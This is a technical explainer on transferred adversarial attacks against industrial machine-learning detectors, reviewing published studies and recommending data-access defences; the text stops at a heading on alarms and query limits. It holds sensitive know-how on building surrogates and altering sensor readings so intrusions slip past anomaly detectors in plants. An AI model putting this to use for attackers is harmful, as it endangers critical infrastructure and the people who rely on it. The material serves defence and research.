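# Protecting industrial machine-learning systems against transferred adversarial attacks

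## What a transferred attack on an industrial model is

In a transfer attack on an industrial machine-learning model, an attacker uses their own substitute model, called the surrogate, to find inputs that make the operator's deployed model, called the target, give a wrong output. For example, small changes to sensor readings that fool the surrogate can fool the target too. Because the attacker does the trial and error on the surrogate, they do not need to see inside the target and may not even need to send it a test input.

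Industrial machine-learning models run in factories, power grids, water works and chemical plants, where they learn from sensor data to recognise equipment faults, flag intrusions and estimate quantities that are hard to measure. They are part of operational technology (OT), the hardware, software and networks that run a physical process, so a wrong output can lead to damaged equipment or a missed emergency. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on industrial AI by when they happen. A poisoning attack contaminates the data a model learns from. An evasion attack alters the inputs of a model already in service. An extraction attack queries a model repeatedly to copy what it has learned. Transfer attacks are evasion attacks, although a successful extraction would give the attacker a very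 good surrogate.

### From sensor to alarm

A sensor might measure the water level in a tank and send the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs the local process. The PLC compares the value with a set point and commands an actuator, such as a pump or valve, to correct any difference. This arrangement is called a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from the PLCs at set intervals, for instance every 5 or 60 seconds, and displays them to operators. A data historian archives the readings.

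The model receives the tank level from the SCADA system or the historian. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on industrial intrusion detectors, divides a typical detector into three stages. Preprocessing cuts the stream of readings into windows of consecutive time steps and may filter them or compute statistics from them. The model turns each window into a score. Post-processing compares the score with a threshold and decides whether to raise an alarm. Many of the detectors in the benchmark use windows of four readings that advance one reading at a time.

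Models also run elsewhere along this path. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with partners in six other countries, gives examples at several levels: small pre-trained models inside the PLC, models that check SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble, and models that predict maintenance needs from historian data. Some companies analyse exported plant data on the business network.

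An attacker could falsify the tank-level reading at several points, with different effects. Ghosh and colleagues place their attacker between the sensor and the PLC, so the false value reaches both the controller and the model, and the pump responds to it. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) place theirs between the PLC and the SCADA system, so the control loop keeps using the true level while operators and the model receive a false one. They add that an attacker might instead exploit software on the historian or on the machine that runs the detector. False sensor readings are an old technique, which the Stuxnet malware used while it slowed down nuclear centrifuges.

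### Fault classifiers, anomaly detectors and soft sensors

A fault classifier identifies the type of fault. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a function that takes the values of *d* sensors over a window of *k* time steps and returns one score for each possible state of the process. State 0 is normal operation, every other number stands for a particular fault, and the state with the highest score is the diagnosis. Training the classifier requires labelled examples of each fault.

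An anomaly detector can do without them, which matters because records of real attacks are scarce. The detectors that Erba and colleagues attacked contain a neural network that has learned to reproduce normal readings at its output. It reproduces normal operation well and unfamiliar operation badly. For *n* sensors with readings xᵢ and reproduced values x̂ᵢ, the detector computes the average squared difference and raises an alarm when

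(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² > θ.

The original detector used the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data as its threshold θ. It also averaged the error over the last few time steps, which suppresses false alarms from single odd readings.

A soft sensor uses easily measured temperatures, pressures and flows to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure, such as the concentration of a product. It outputs a number on a continuous scale, so it is a regression model, unlike a fault classifier.

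### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Write *x* for the original window of readings, *f* for the model and δ for the change. In the version that Pozdnyakov and colleagues use, the attacker looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Under the second condition, no value in the window may change by more than ε, the perturbation size. Studies usually give ε in the units of the scaled data. If a level sensor covers 0 to 5 metres and the scaling maps that range to 0 to 1, then ε = 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 centimetres in every reading. If a study scales by standard deviation instead, the same ε corresponds to a different physical change, so readers need to check the scaling before comparing ε values from two papers.

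The formula assumes that the original output f(x) was correct. It also needs adapting for a soft sensor, whose estimate shifts slightly with almost any change of input, so that an attack counts as successful only if it moves the estimate by more than the process can tolerate. Instead of limiting the attacker with ε, Erba and colleagues limit the number of sensors the attacker can alter to *k* out of *n*. That limit suits an intruder who has taken over one substation and can write any values there, while a small ε across all sensors suits one who can slightly change every reading in the plant.

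### What the attacker knows and can observe

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. Researchers study this case mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to send it inputs. Grey-box attackers fall anywhere between the two. They might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data with the same distribution as the training data.

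Industrial studies do not apply these labels uniformly. Ghosh and colleagues call their attacker black-box, although one of their two attacks relies on data statistically similar to the target's training data, an assumption classed as grey-box in the NIST taxonomy. Pozdnyakov and colleagues let a black-box attacker send the model a limited number of requests, while Erba and colleagues allow none. A result against "a black-box attacker" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what access that attacker had.

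In a query attack, unlike a transfer attack, the attacker sends an input to the target model, observes the output, adjusts the input and tries again. Some query attacks use the model's confidence scores and others only its final decision. According to NIST, recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for an online service that anyone can query. In a plant, however, a failed query may set off the alarm that the attacker wants to avoid, which is why Erba and colleagues rule queries out.

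A transfer attack moves the search to the attacker's own computer. In the formulation in *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks on image classifiers, the attacker picks the change

δ = argmax L(f′(x + z), y), over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

Here f′ is the surrogate model, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, which measures how far an output is from y. The attacker then adds δ to the input of the target model f. The formula does not include f, so the attack succeeds only to the extent that f and f′ make the same mistakes.

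In practice the two kinds of attack can overlap. The surrogate attack in *FEVA-ICS* compares each surrogate's outputs with the target's and stops at the first surrogate that agrees in more than 95 percent of cases. This comparison requires observing the target's outputs, either by querying the target or by watching when alarms go off.

### What a transfer attacker needs

A transferred attack requires data similar to the target's, a surrogate model, a guess at the preprocessing, and a way to alter the target model's input.

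An attacker can get similar data by listening to the traffic between the PLCs and the SCADA system, as Erba and colleagues assume, or by obtaining a copy of the archive. CISA warns that intruders can use centralised plant data to plan more targeted damage. An anomaly detector learns from normal operation, which an attacker can record by listening to the network, but imitating a fault classifier takes labelled examples of faults, which network traffic alone does not supply.

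The surrogate must perform the same task as the target, but it can be a different type of model. Ghosh and colleagues prepared three neural networks of increasing complexity, the last of which had a memory for earlier readings, and used them to attack targets that included decision trees and other methods quite unlike neural networks.

The surrogate must also take in the data in roughly the same form as the target. If the target reads windows of four time steps and the surrogate reads windows of sixty, a change spread over sixty steps may leave too little in any four to affect the target. In Ghosh and colleagues' setup, the attacker does not know the preprocessing and estimates only the window length and the step between windows from observed inputs and outputs. The attacker still does not know which filters or computed statistics the target uses, and each can weaken or distort a change before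 it reaches the model.

To meet the last requirement, the attacker must get false values into the plant's data path. This has no real counterpart in attacks on online image services, where anyone can upload a picture. Erba and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker. The first reads and writes every signal, perhaps through the central SCADA system. The second reads every signal but can write only those of one substation. The third reads and writes only that substation's signals. Fewer signals generally mean a weaker attack, but a few can be enough. On WADI, a physical water distribution test bed in Singapore, altering 4 of 82 sensors cut the detection rate (the share of truly anomalous readings that the detector flags) from 0.68 to 0.12. This result is evidence about access more than about transfer, since the study also includes white-box attacks.

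### Hiding trouble and raising false alarms

Attackers may want to hide an intrusion, so that the detector reports normal operation while someone manipulates the process. The same method would hide a genuine fault. They may instead want to cause so many false alarms that operators can no longer tell which alarms deserve attention, which Ghosh and colleagues call alert fatigue. If y = 1 marks an attack and y = 0 normal operation, hiding an intrusion means f(x + δ) = 0 when y = 1, and causing a false alarm means f(x + δ) = 1 when y = 0.

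False alarms do harm even if no intrusion follows. CISA lists unnecessary downtime and errors by distracted operators among their effects. Flooding operators with false alarms is probably also easier for a transfer attacker than hiding an intrusion. To hide an intrusion that lasts an hour, the attacker has to keep the alarm silent for the whole hour, which a method that works on only half of all windows can't do. The same success rate on normal data would be enough to flood the control room with alarms.

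An attack might make a fault classifier report the wrong fault, so that the maintenance crew goes to the wrong machine. It might also make a soft sensor give a wrong estimate, which leads an operator or an automatic controller to adjust a process that was running correctly.

### The usual test beds

Most experiments use a handful of public datasets. The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant with numbered faults, and researchers use it mainly for fault classifiers. SWaT is a physical water treatment test bed. Its dataset covers 11 days and 51 sensor and actuator signals, with attacks in about 12 percent of roughly 450,000 records. BATADAL comes from a competition held in 2016 and 2017 and simulates a water distribution network under 14 attacks. Erba and colleagues count 43 variables in it. Ghosh and colleagues count 44, and about a tenth of the BATADAL records they use fall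 within an attack. A working plant would see attacks far more rarely, so the balance between true and false alarms in these experiments does not apply to daily operation.

### How plant data differ from images

Researchers devised many of the standard attack methods for images, but plant data restrict an attacker in ways that images do not. An attacker can spread a change over 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, but over only 51 in one time step of SWaT. Some of those 51 values are the states of pumps and valves, which are either on or off and cannot be changed slightly. Every sensor also has a range outside which a value is plainly false. The NIST taxonomy cites network security research in which attacks borrowed from continuous domains, such as images, produced inputs that could not exist.

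Physical relations between the variables are harder for an attacker to preserve. If more water flows into a tank and nothing else changes, the level has to rise, and a detector that has learned this will react to a false level that stays flat. Erba and colleagues showed the effect of breaking such relations with a replay attack, in which the attacker covers up an intrusion with recordings of normal operation. When the attacker controlled less than 95 percent of the signals, the replay increased the number of alarms because the recorded signals did not match the live ones.

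Time adds further limits. A thermometer that jumps from 10 to 50 degrees at once would draw attention even without machine learning, so Ghosh and colleagues cap how fast δ may change from one time step to the next. Overlapping windows impose a stricter condition. If each window holds four readings and advances by one, each reading appears in four windows. An attacker who works out the best change for each window separately may end up with four different values for the same reading, but can send only one. The attacker must also finish the computation before the next reading is due, whereas someone altering a photograph has no such deadline.

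The surrogate attacks in *FEVA-ICS* keep values within valid ranges, change them gradually and keep overlapping windows consistent. They do not enforce the relations between sensors, so some transferred examples may combine readings that no real process would produce together. Ghosh and colleagues approximate these relations only in their query attack.

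## When an attack built on one model also fools another

Two models that are trained for the same task on similar data tend to learn the same relationships. If high reactor pressure usually accompanies a certain fault, a decision tree and a neural network will probably both use pressure to recognise it, and a falsely low pressure reading will make both less likely to report the fault. An attacker who finds this weakness in a surrogate model therefore has reason to expect it in the target.

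The models differ more in how much they rely on sensors that carry little information or duplicate one another. Two thermometers on the same vessel give almost the same reading, so one model may rely on the left thermometer and the other on the right. Both work equally well until somebody falsifies one of the readings. A transferred attack therefore usually keeps only part of the effect it had on the surrogate.

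### An example with three sensors

Suppose the target is an anomaly detector that multiplies each of three scaled readings by a weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. Its weights are (0.8, −0.5, 0.3). An attacker trains a surrogate on similar data and gets (0.7, −0.6, −0.1). In both models, a high first reading and a low second reading raise the sum. A high third reading raises the target's sum but slightly lowers the surrogate's.

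The attacker wants to hide an intrusion by lowering the target's score, and can change each reading by at most ε = 0.1. To lower the score most, the attacker shifts each sensor's reading by the full 0.1 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. An attacker who knows the target uses the signs of the target's weights, while a transfer attacker uses those of the surrogate's weights.

| Sensor | Target weight | Surrogate weight | White-box change | Effect on target | Transferred change | Effect on target |
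|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.05 | +0.1 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.03 | +0.1 | +0.03 |
| Total | | | | −0.16 | | −0.10 |

Suppose the intrusion puts the target's score 0.12 above the threshold. The white-box attack lowers the score by 0.16 and silences the alarm. The transferred attack lowers it by only 0.10, so the score stays 0.02 above the threshold and the alarm still sounds. The attacker gets no warning of this, because the same change lowers the surrogate's score by 0.14, more than the 0.12 needed. The attacker would need ε = 0.12 to silence the alarm with this surrogate, but only ε = 0.075 with full knowledge of the target. An attacker with an imperfect surrogate therefore has to make larger changes, which are easier to notice.

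Real models have many more inputs, and the attack's effect then depends almost entirely on how many signs match. If a model has 100 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.02, a white-box attack with ε = 0.1 moves the score by 0.20. A surrogate with 80 correct signs moves it by 0.12, and one with 60 correct signs by 0.04. Random signs typically move it by about 0.02, in either direction. An attacker therefore needs a good surrogate to do much better than random noise.

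### Alignment, sensitivity and complexity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, carried this reasoning over to nonlinear models. For small changes, a neural network behaves almost like a linear model. Its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input increases, takes the place of the weights. Let *g* be the target's gradient and φ the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. If the attacker limits the overall (Euclidean) length of the change to ε, a step along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by approximately

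ε · ‖g‖ · cos φ.

The cosine measures gradient alignment. It is 1 if both models respond most strongly to the same combination of input changes and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular. The length ‖g‖ measures the target's sensitivity. If it is small, an attack achieves little, even with a perfectly aligned surrogate or white-box access to the target.

In the three-sensor example, the cosine between the two gradients is 0.90, so an attack with a limit on overall length keeps 90 percent of the white-box effect. With a separate limit on each sensor, the attack keeps only 62.5 percent (0.10 of 0.16), because the attacker takes a full step on the third sensor even though the surrogate barely depends on it, and that step goes in the wrong direction for the target model. High alignment between two gradients therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack with per-sensor limits will transfer well.

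The surrogate's complexity also affects whether an attack transfers. A very flexible model can have a jagged loss, with many small peaks that reflect accidents of its training data. An attack that climbs the loss step by step may stop on one of these peaks, and the resulting change to the input can fail even against the same type of model trained on other data. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models, whose loss is smoother, usually make better surrogates, so an attacker does not need a surrogate as complex as the target.

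Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Others use the whole permitted change to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible, and these transfer better because they leave room for differences between the models. In the three-sensor example, an attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate's alarm disappears will usually stop too early to fool the target.

Decision trees have no useful gradient, since their output stays constant until a reading crosses a split value and then jumps. This doesn't protect them from transfer, because the attacker needs gradients only from the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues included random forests, linear classifiers and neural networks in their study. Their data were handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces, so experiments on sensor data are needed to measure how strong these effects are in a plant. Some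 researchers have turned gradient alignment and related quantities into scores for predicting transfer, which need to be tested.

### Charging stations and a clean room

*Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks built on one neural surrogate and used against six anomaly detectors. Four combine many decision trees (CatBoost, LightGBM, XGBoost and a random forest). The other two are neural networks, which the paper calls MLP and DNN.

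The charging-station dataset describes each session by six features, such as energy, fee, duration and connector type. The original records were all normal, so an earlier research team randomly altered 20 percent of them to serve as anomalies. The clean-room dataset has 11 features and comes from a small test bed that imitates the controlled air of a semiconductor factory. Its anomalies, such as excessive humidity or gas, arose while the sensors were running.

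The attacker doesn't know the target's architecture but has both the training and test data. The attack changes only continuous features and keeps each within its valid range. It doesn't keep the features consistent with one another, so a falsified charging record could show a fee that doesn't match the energy delivered.

These are the detection rates under one of the four attack methods, a gradient attack with momentum:

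| Detector | Charging, no attack | ε = 0.11 | ε = 0.21 | Clean room, no attack | ε = 0.11 | ε = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.921 | 0.835 | 0.747 | 0.978 | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| LightGBM | 0.892 | 0.812 | 0.724 | 0.963 | 0.896 | 0.881 |
| Random forest | 0.910 | 0.828 | 0.744 | 0.955 | 0.903 | 0.866 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.746 | 0.970 | 0.881 | 0.851 |
| MLP | 0.927 | 0.886 | 0.830 | 0.582 | 0.567 | 0.560 |
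| DNN | 0.725 | 0.680 | 0.633 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 |

On the charging data, the surrogate was a neural network, but being a different type of model did not protect the tree-based detectors. Every one of them lost more performance than either neural network. CatBoost and the MLP started out almost equal, but at ε = 0.21 CatBoost had lost 17 percentage points and the MLP 10.

In the clean-room tests, the DNN's detection rate did not fall at either perturbation size, but it had missed more than half of the anomalies before the attack. A detector that flags only glaring anomalies can seem robust because those anomalies lie far from its decision boundary. Operators would still prefer CatBoost, which caught 90 percent at ε = 0.21. The clean-room rates move in steps of 1/134, which suggests a test set of 134 anomalies, so differences of one or two percentage points amount to only one to three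 cases.

Meskini and colleagues define an attack's success rate as the share of anomalies that the detector misses, including those it would have missed without the attack. On the charging data, CatBoost missed 7.9 percent of anomalies without an attack and 16.5 percent at ε = 0.11, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The attack therefore hid about 9 percent of the anomalies that CatBoost would otherwise have caught, compared with about 4 percent for the MLP. At ε = 0.21, these figures are 19 percent for CatBoost and 10 percent for the MLP.

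The success rates printed in the paper are much lower than those calculated from its own formula. For CatBoost without an attack, the paper gives 1.22 percent instead of 7.9. The paper's claim that evasion reaches around 2 percent at ε = 0.11 and becomes threatening above that size is based on these lower figures. The detection rates are safer to rely on, and they already fall substantially at ε = 0.11.

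Two of the other three attack methods gave results similar to those in the table. The third, DIM, randomly transforms the input during the search, an idea from image research. It lowered CatBoost's detection rate only to 0.894 at ε = 0.21 on the charging data, but worked about as well as the others on the clean-room data. The choice of attack method can matter as much as the choice of target, so a test with a single method may miss the danger.

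### Grid events and five neural networks

Cheng, Yu and Follum (2025), in *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability*, measured transfer in both directions between five neural networks. Their data come from 40 phasor measurement units, devices that recorded voltage, current and frequency on the western United States transmission grid in 2016 and 2017. The researchers labelled 1,204 samples as a line event, a generator event, an oscillation or normal operation. Each sample contains 12 seconds of data from the 40 units, at 30 readings per second for four variables, or 57,600 values.

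All five networks learned from the same dataset. The researchers made adversarial examples on one network and counted the percentage that another network also misclassified. This definition of the transfer rate does not subtract samples that the other network would have misclassified without any change. The following percentages are for a simple attack that takes one step along the signs of the gradient, as in the three-sensor example:

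| Surrogate | VGG-13 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 87.0 | 11.0 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 20.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 6.8 | 97.5 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 95.4 | 10.3 | 19.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 22.8 | 39.3 | 32.3 | 100 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 22.2 | 14.7 | 40.4 | 94.6 |

Each network was easy to fool with examples made on itself, but examples made on one network fooled a different one about 20 percent of the time, averaged over the 20 pairs. The highest rates were between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which share a design but differ in depth. With another attack method, the rate from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 reached 64.4 percent, the highest in the study. A shared architecture evidently helped the attacker in this study, whereas in the charging-station experiment the target closest in type to the surrogate was among the least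 affected. This may be because the tree-based detectors in the charging-station experiment could have been easier to fool than the networks, whatever the surrogate.

Transfer also depends on direction. Examples made on the shallower ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-50 in 61 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent in the other direction. ResNet-18 was the best surrogate for every other network, as Demontis and colleagues would predict for a simpler model. But MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, was the worst surrogate. A smaller network doesn't necessarily have a smoother loss, so an operator can't tell from parameter counts which surrogate would produce the most transferable attacks.

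Cheng and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer less well on grid data than on images, where they say transfer rates can exceed 60 percent between architectures. Rates on images also vary with the attack and the target model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made examples on ResNet-50 with many attack methods. The same one-step attack fooled an image version of VGG in 55 percent of cases and a vision transformer, a very different type of network, in 12 percent. A more elaborate method raised these figures to 85 and 46 percent. The low rates on grid data may therefore partly reflect the attack methods used there, none of which was designed for transfer.

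A surrogate model can help an attacker who has some query access, even if attacks built on it rarely transfer. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues limited the attacker to 1,000 queries per sample and required the altered signal to keep a realistic noise level. Against ResNet-50, the best attack using queries alone succeeded 43 percent of the time. Adding guidance from a ResNet-18 surrogate raised this to 63 percent and cut the average number of queries from 715 to 404. Against VGG-13, for which ResNet-18 is a poorer surrogate, the success rate rose only from 43 to 47 percent.

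### Making or finding a better surrogate

If attacks built on irregular surrogates transfer badly, an attacker may do better with a simpler surrogate. *Toward Transferable Adversarial Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) tested this on detectors that learn to reproduce normal network traffic, much like the sensor-based anomaly detectors that Erba and colleagues attacked. Methods that improve transfer on images helped little, because an attacker can change only a few features of network traffic without breaking the protocol or the malicious content. The researchers then made the surrogate linear by removing its activation functions, the nonlinear steps between its layers, but nothing else. Attacks built on this linear surrogate transferred significantly better to nonlinear detectors. A defender who tests only with a faithful copy of the deployed detector could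 therefore underestimate the attack.

An attacker can also make up for not knowing the model by knowing the machine it monitors. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, studied classifiers that recognise bearing faults from vibration. Each state of a bearing produces characteristic frequencies, and any accurate classifier probably depends on them. In one of their datasets, a healthy bearing had strong components at about 4.2 and 8.4 kHz. Standard attacks could make the surrogate classify a faulty bearing as healthy without creating these components, which suggests that the attacks exploited peculiarities of the surrogate.

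Lee and colleagues altered the frequency content as well as the waveform. On two bearing datasets, their attack lowered the target models' performance by about 13 and 19 percentage points more than existing methods did. The advantage comes from the physics of bearings, which an attacker can look up. Replacing one accurate classifier with another would not remove this advantage, as long as both use the same frequencies.

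Earlier results from the process industry are more mixed. Zhuo, Yin and Ge (2022), in *Attack and Defense*, built a benchmark of attacks on fault classifiers and fault detectors for the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. Their black-box attack on classifiers was nearly as strong as a white-box attack with a single gradient step, but a "universal transferable" attack was not significantly stronger than random noise. Universal attacks apply one fixed change to many inputs, so they have to work across different process states as well as different models. Changes fitted to each input might still transfer. Zhuo and colleagues also found fault detectors more robust than fault classifiers, so a transfer rate measured on one kind of model may not hold for the other.

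### A jamming detector that hardly moved

CITADEL, a system that detects radio jamming on industrial Wi-Fi links, is the clearest example of transferred attacks failing. For each incoming packet, a Wi-Fi receiver estimates how the radio channel has changed the signal's strength and phase in 52 narrow frequency bands. A jammer adds energy that disturbs this pattern. A very small neural network on the sensor node screens the measurements and passes suspicious ones to a larger computer. There, a classifier identifies the type of jamming, and the system computes three measures of how unusual the signal is. The attacker tries to make jammed traffic look normal.

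In *CITADEL*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) built four surrogates of different designs, including an imitation of the whole system and a group of three classifiers. They trained the surrogates on data from the same distribution as the target's and tested the transferred examples on seven kinds of jamming, with 4,096 samples each. The adversarial changes had to be consistent with the channel's noise level, vary smoothly over time and preserve the relations between neighbouring frequency bands.

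With the largest permitted change, attacks built on the strongest surrogate hid an average of 0.37 percent of the jammed samples from CITADEL. The rate was zero for four of the seven kinds of jamming and highest, at 1.95 percent, for short bursts with a triangular waveform. CITADEL already missed about 5 percent of those bursts without any attack, so the attack may not have caused any additional misses.

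White-box attacks, which have full access to the model, did little better. They made the classifier label at most 2.3 percent of samples of any known jamming type as normal, and the measures of unusualness caught most of those. Changes within the permitted range barely affect CITADEL's output. The three-sensor detector would behave the same way if the intrusion put its score 2.0 above the threshold, because lowering the score by 0.16 would still leave it above the threshold. The low transfer rates therefore reflect the target and the limit on the changes more than differences between the models.

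A query attack with up to 5,000 queries per sample hid 11.7 percent of the triangular bursts, a higher rate than the white-box attacks achieved on the jamming types the researchers tested them on. Bouferroum and colleagues attribute this to CITADEL's two stages, whose gradients point in unrelated directions and hamper attacks that follow them. If they are right, the gradient attacks did not find the most harmful change, and the danger could be greater than their low success rates suggest.

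Magmaw, a published attack that trains a generator on surrogate models to produce adversarial changes and then uses it against the target, was much more successful. It got 57.9 percent of samples of one jamming type past the complete system at the largest permitted change, and 16.3 percent at half that size. This is also a transfer attack, so the figures below 2 percent apply only to examples that the researchers optimised one at a time.

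Bouferroum and colleagues do not regard the 57.9 percent as a breach, because Magmaw mainly defeats the small network on the sensor node and the larger system would recognise almost all of the jamming if it received the samples. They also argue that any jamming that matters to the link would have to disturb the signal visibly. But the larger system analyses only what the sensor node passes on, so the operator gets no alarm for a jammed sample that stops there.

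The researchers ran the experiment in a laboratory with one model of jammer and applied the changes in software instead of transmitting them. Transmission would probably weaken an attacker's changes further. But moving people and metal surfaces in a factory could also disturb the detector, so the net effect is uncertain.

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the gap between the CITADEL and charging-station results probably comes from the size of the changes. CITADEL's ε of 0.10 is a tenth of a standard deviation. Meskini and colleagues tested values up to 0.91, which suggests that they scaled each feature to a range from 0 to 1. For the earlier example of a 5-metre level sensor with a standard deviation of half a metre, ε = 0.10 on CITADEL's scale would be 5 centimetres, while ε = 0.11 on the 0-to-1 scale would be 55 centimetres. The charging-station experiment also included ε = 0.01,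 which would be 5 centimetres for this sensor. None of its six detectors lost more than half a percentage point at that size, so the two studies agree better than their headline figures suggest.

An operator needs both the white-box and transfer success rates to tell whether a transferred attack failed because the surrogate was weak or because the target was robust. In the power-grid study, white-box attacks succeeded in 86 to 100 percent of cases, while transferred attacks often succeeded in fewer than 20 percent. The transferred attacks lost most of their effect because the networks differed, so a better surrogate could restore it. CITADEL resisted both white-box and transferred gradient attacks, so a better surrogate would have made the same method little more effective.

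The attacker had ample data in all three experiments. Meskini and colleagues gave the attacker the training set itself, Cheng and colleagues trained all networks on one dataset, and the CITADEL surrogates learned from the same distribution as the target. *Robust Adversarial Attacks on Imperfect Deep Neural Networks in Fault Classification* (2024) points out that industrial data are often scarce and of poor quality, so an outsider will struggle to build a surrogate with accurate decision boundaries. The measured rates therefore probably overstate what an attacker with a few days of intercepted readings could do. They are more realistic for an insider or someone who has copied the plant's archive.

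The studies also define a successful attack differently. The power-grid study counts any wrong answer from the network, even if it mistakes one type of grid disturbance for another. In the other two, the attacker must make an anomaly or a jammed signal pass as normal. Operators who receive the wrong fault name still know that something has happened, so a 20 percent transfer rate between event classifiers does not mean that one event in five would go unnoticed.

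## Restricting access to data, models and sensor signals

A transfer attacker needs data similar to the target's, a surrogate model that takes inputs in roughly the same form, and a way to feed the target false values. Operators can make all three harder to get, mostly with ordinary security measures. An operator can replace a stolen password within minutes but can't take back a stolen archive of readings, and the physical relations in those readings may hold for as long as the plant runs.

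### Plant data

The attackers in the charging-station, power-grid and jamming experiments all had the target's training data or data from the same distribution. Image researchers often assume the same access. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that supposedly black-box attacks relied on the target's training dataset and the number of classes the target distinguishes. Many image collections are public, so an attacker can download them. A plant's readings stay private unless someone releases or steals them, so operators have a form of control that developers of image classifiers often lack.

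The first step is to find every copy of the data. Besides the historian, copies may exist in exports on the business network, backups, files on engineers' laptops and extracts that a supplier took away to train the model. For each copy, the operator can restrict who may read it, log large exports and require suppliers to delete their extracts when the contract ends. Encrypting traffic on the plant network stops an intruder from reading sensor values in transit, unless the intruder has taken over the server that decrypts them.

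Fault records should have the tightest access controls, because an attacker who wants to imitate a fault classifier can't get them by intercepting network traffic. They are usually in maintenance logs, and if the operator stores those logs separately from the sensor readings, under different permissions, an attacker has to break into two systems to get both.

Companies sometimes share plant data with researchers after removing the sensor names and rescaling the values. Rescaling protects very little. Suppose the operator publishes z = ax + b instead of each reading x, and keeps the positive number a and the number b secret. Many models begin by standardising their data, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. But

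(z − mean(z)) / sd(z) = (x − mean(x)) / sd(x),

so the secret numbers cancel and the surrogate learns from the same inputs as it would with the original data. The attacker still has to work out which column belongs to which sensor, but a short recording of live readings may be enough for that. Data from a test rig or a simulator are safer to publish.

A stolen archive also lets the attacker do the slow work in advance instead of between two live readings. *GENADA* (2026) describes a generative model trained to produce transferable changes to time series directly. The aim was for the trained generator to run at least about as fast as standard attack methods.

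Even if a plant controls its data perfectly, an attacker still has other sources for building a surrogate model. A sister plant may use the same equipment, and a process simulator may reproduce the main relations between temperatures, pressures and flows. The attack on bearing classifiers was effective partly because it used vibration frequencies that anyone can look up. A surrogate built from such sources will probably be worse than one trained on the plant's own archive, but it may still be good enough for an attack.

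### Design details

A transfer attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker knows the target's architecture, window length, preprocessing and input signals. In the power-grid experiment, attacks transferred best between two networks that shared a design. Knowing which signals the target reads can be just as useful. Suppose a detector reads 20 of a plant's 50 signals and an attacker can alter five. If the attacker picks five at random, the detector reads only two of them on average, and altering the other three risks discovery without affecting the detector.

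An attacker who wrongly guesses a model's design may achieve little. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) used one forecasting model, which predicts the next values of a time series, to build three standard attacks, then tested them on three forecasters of other designs. On one dataset, the attacks raised the targets' squared error by only 4 to 7 percent. Another method, MI-TGAM, did better on almost every pair of models, so these figures don't show the most an attacker could do.

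Operators can keep design details out of tender documents, conference talks and job advertisements, and can limit who reads the configuration files. This works less well for a commercial detector used at many plants, because an attacker can buy a copy or study it at the least protected plant. Attackers can also do without some of the details. The attacker in *FEVA-ICS* estimates the window length from the target's behaviour. An attacker who can't do that can build surrogates with several window lengths and look for a change that fools all of them. *Beyond Boundaries* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of transferable attacks, describes earlier work in which attacks built on several models at once transferred better.

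The model file needs stricter protection than any description of it, because an attacker who copies it has white-box access. The attacker can also test any number of inputs on the stolen copy without leaving a trace in the plant's logs. Every duplicate needs the same protection, including small models inside PLCs and test versions on a supplier's computer.

### Alarms, scores and query limits

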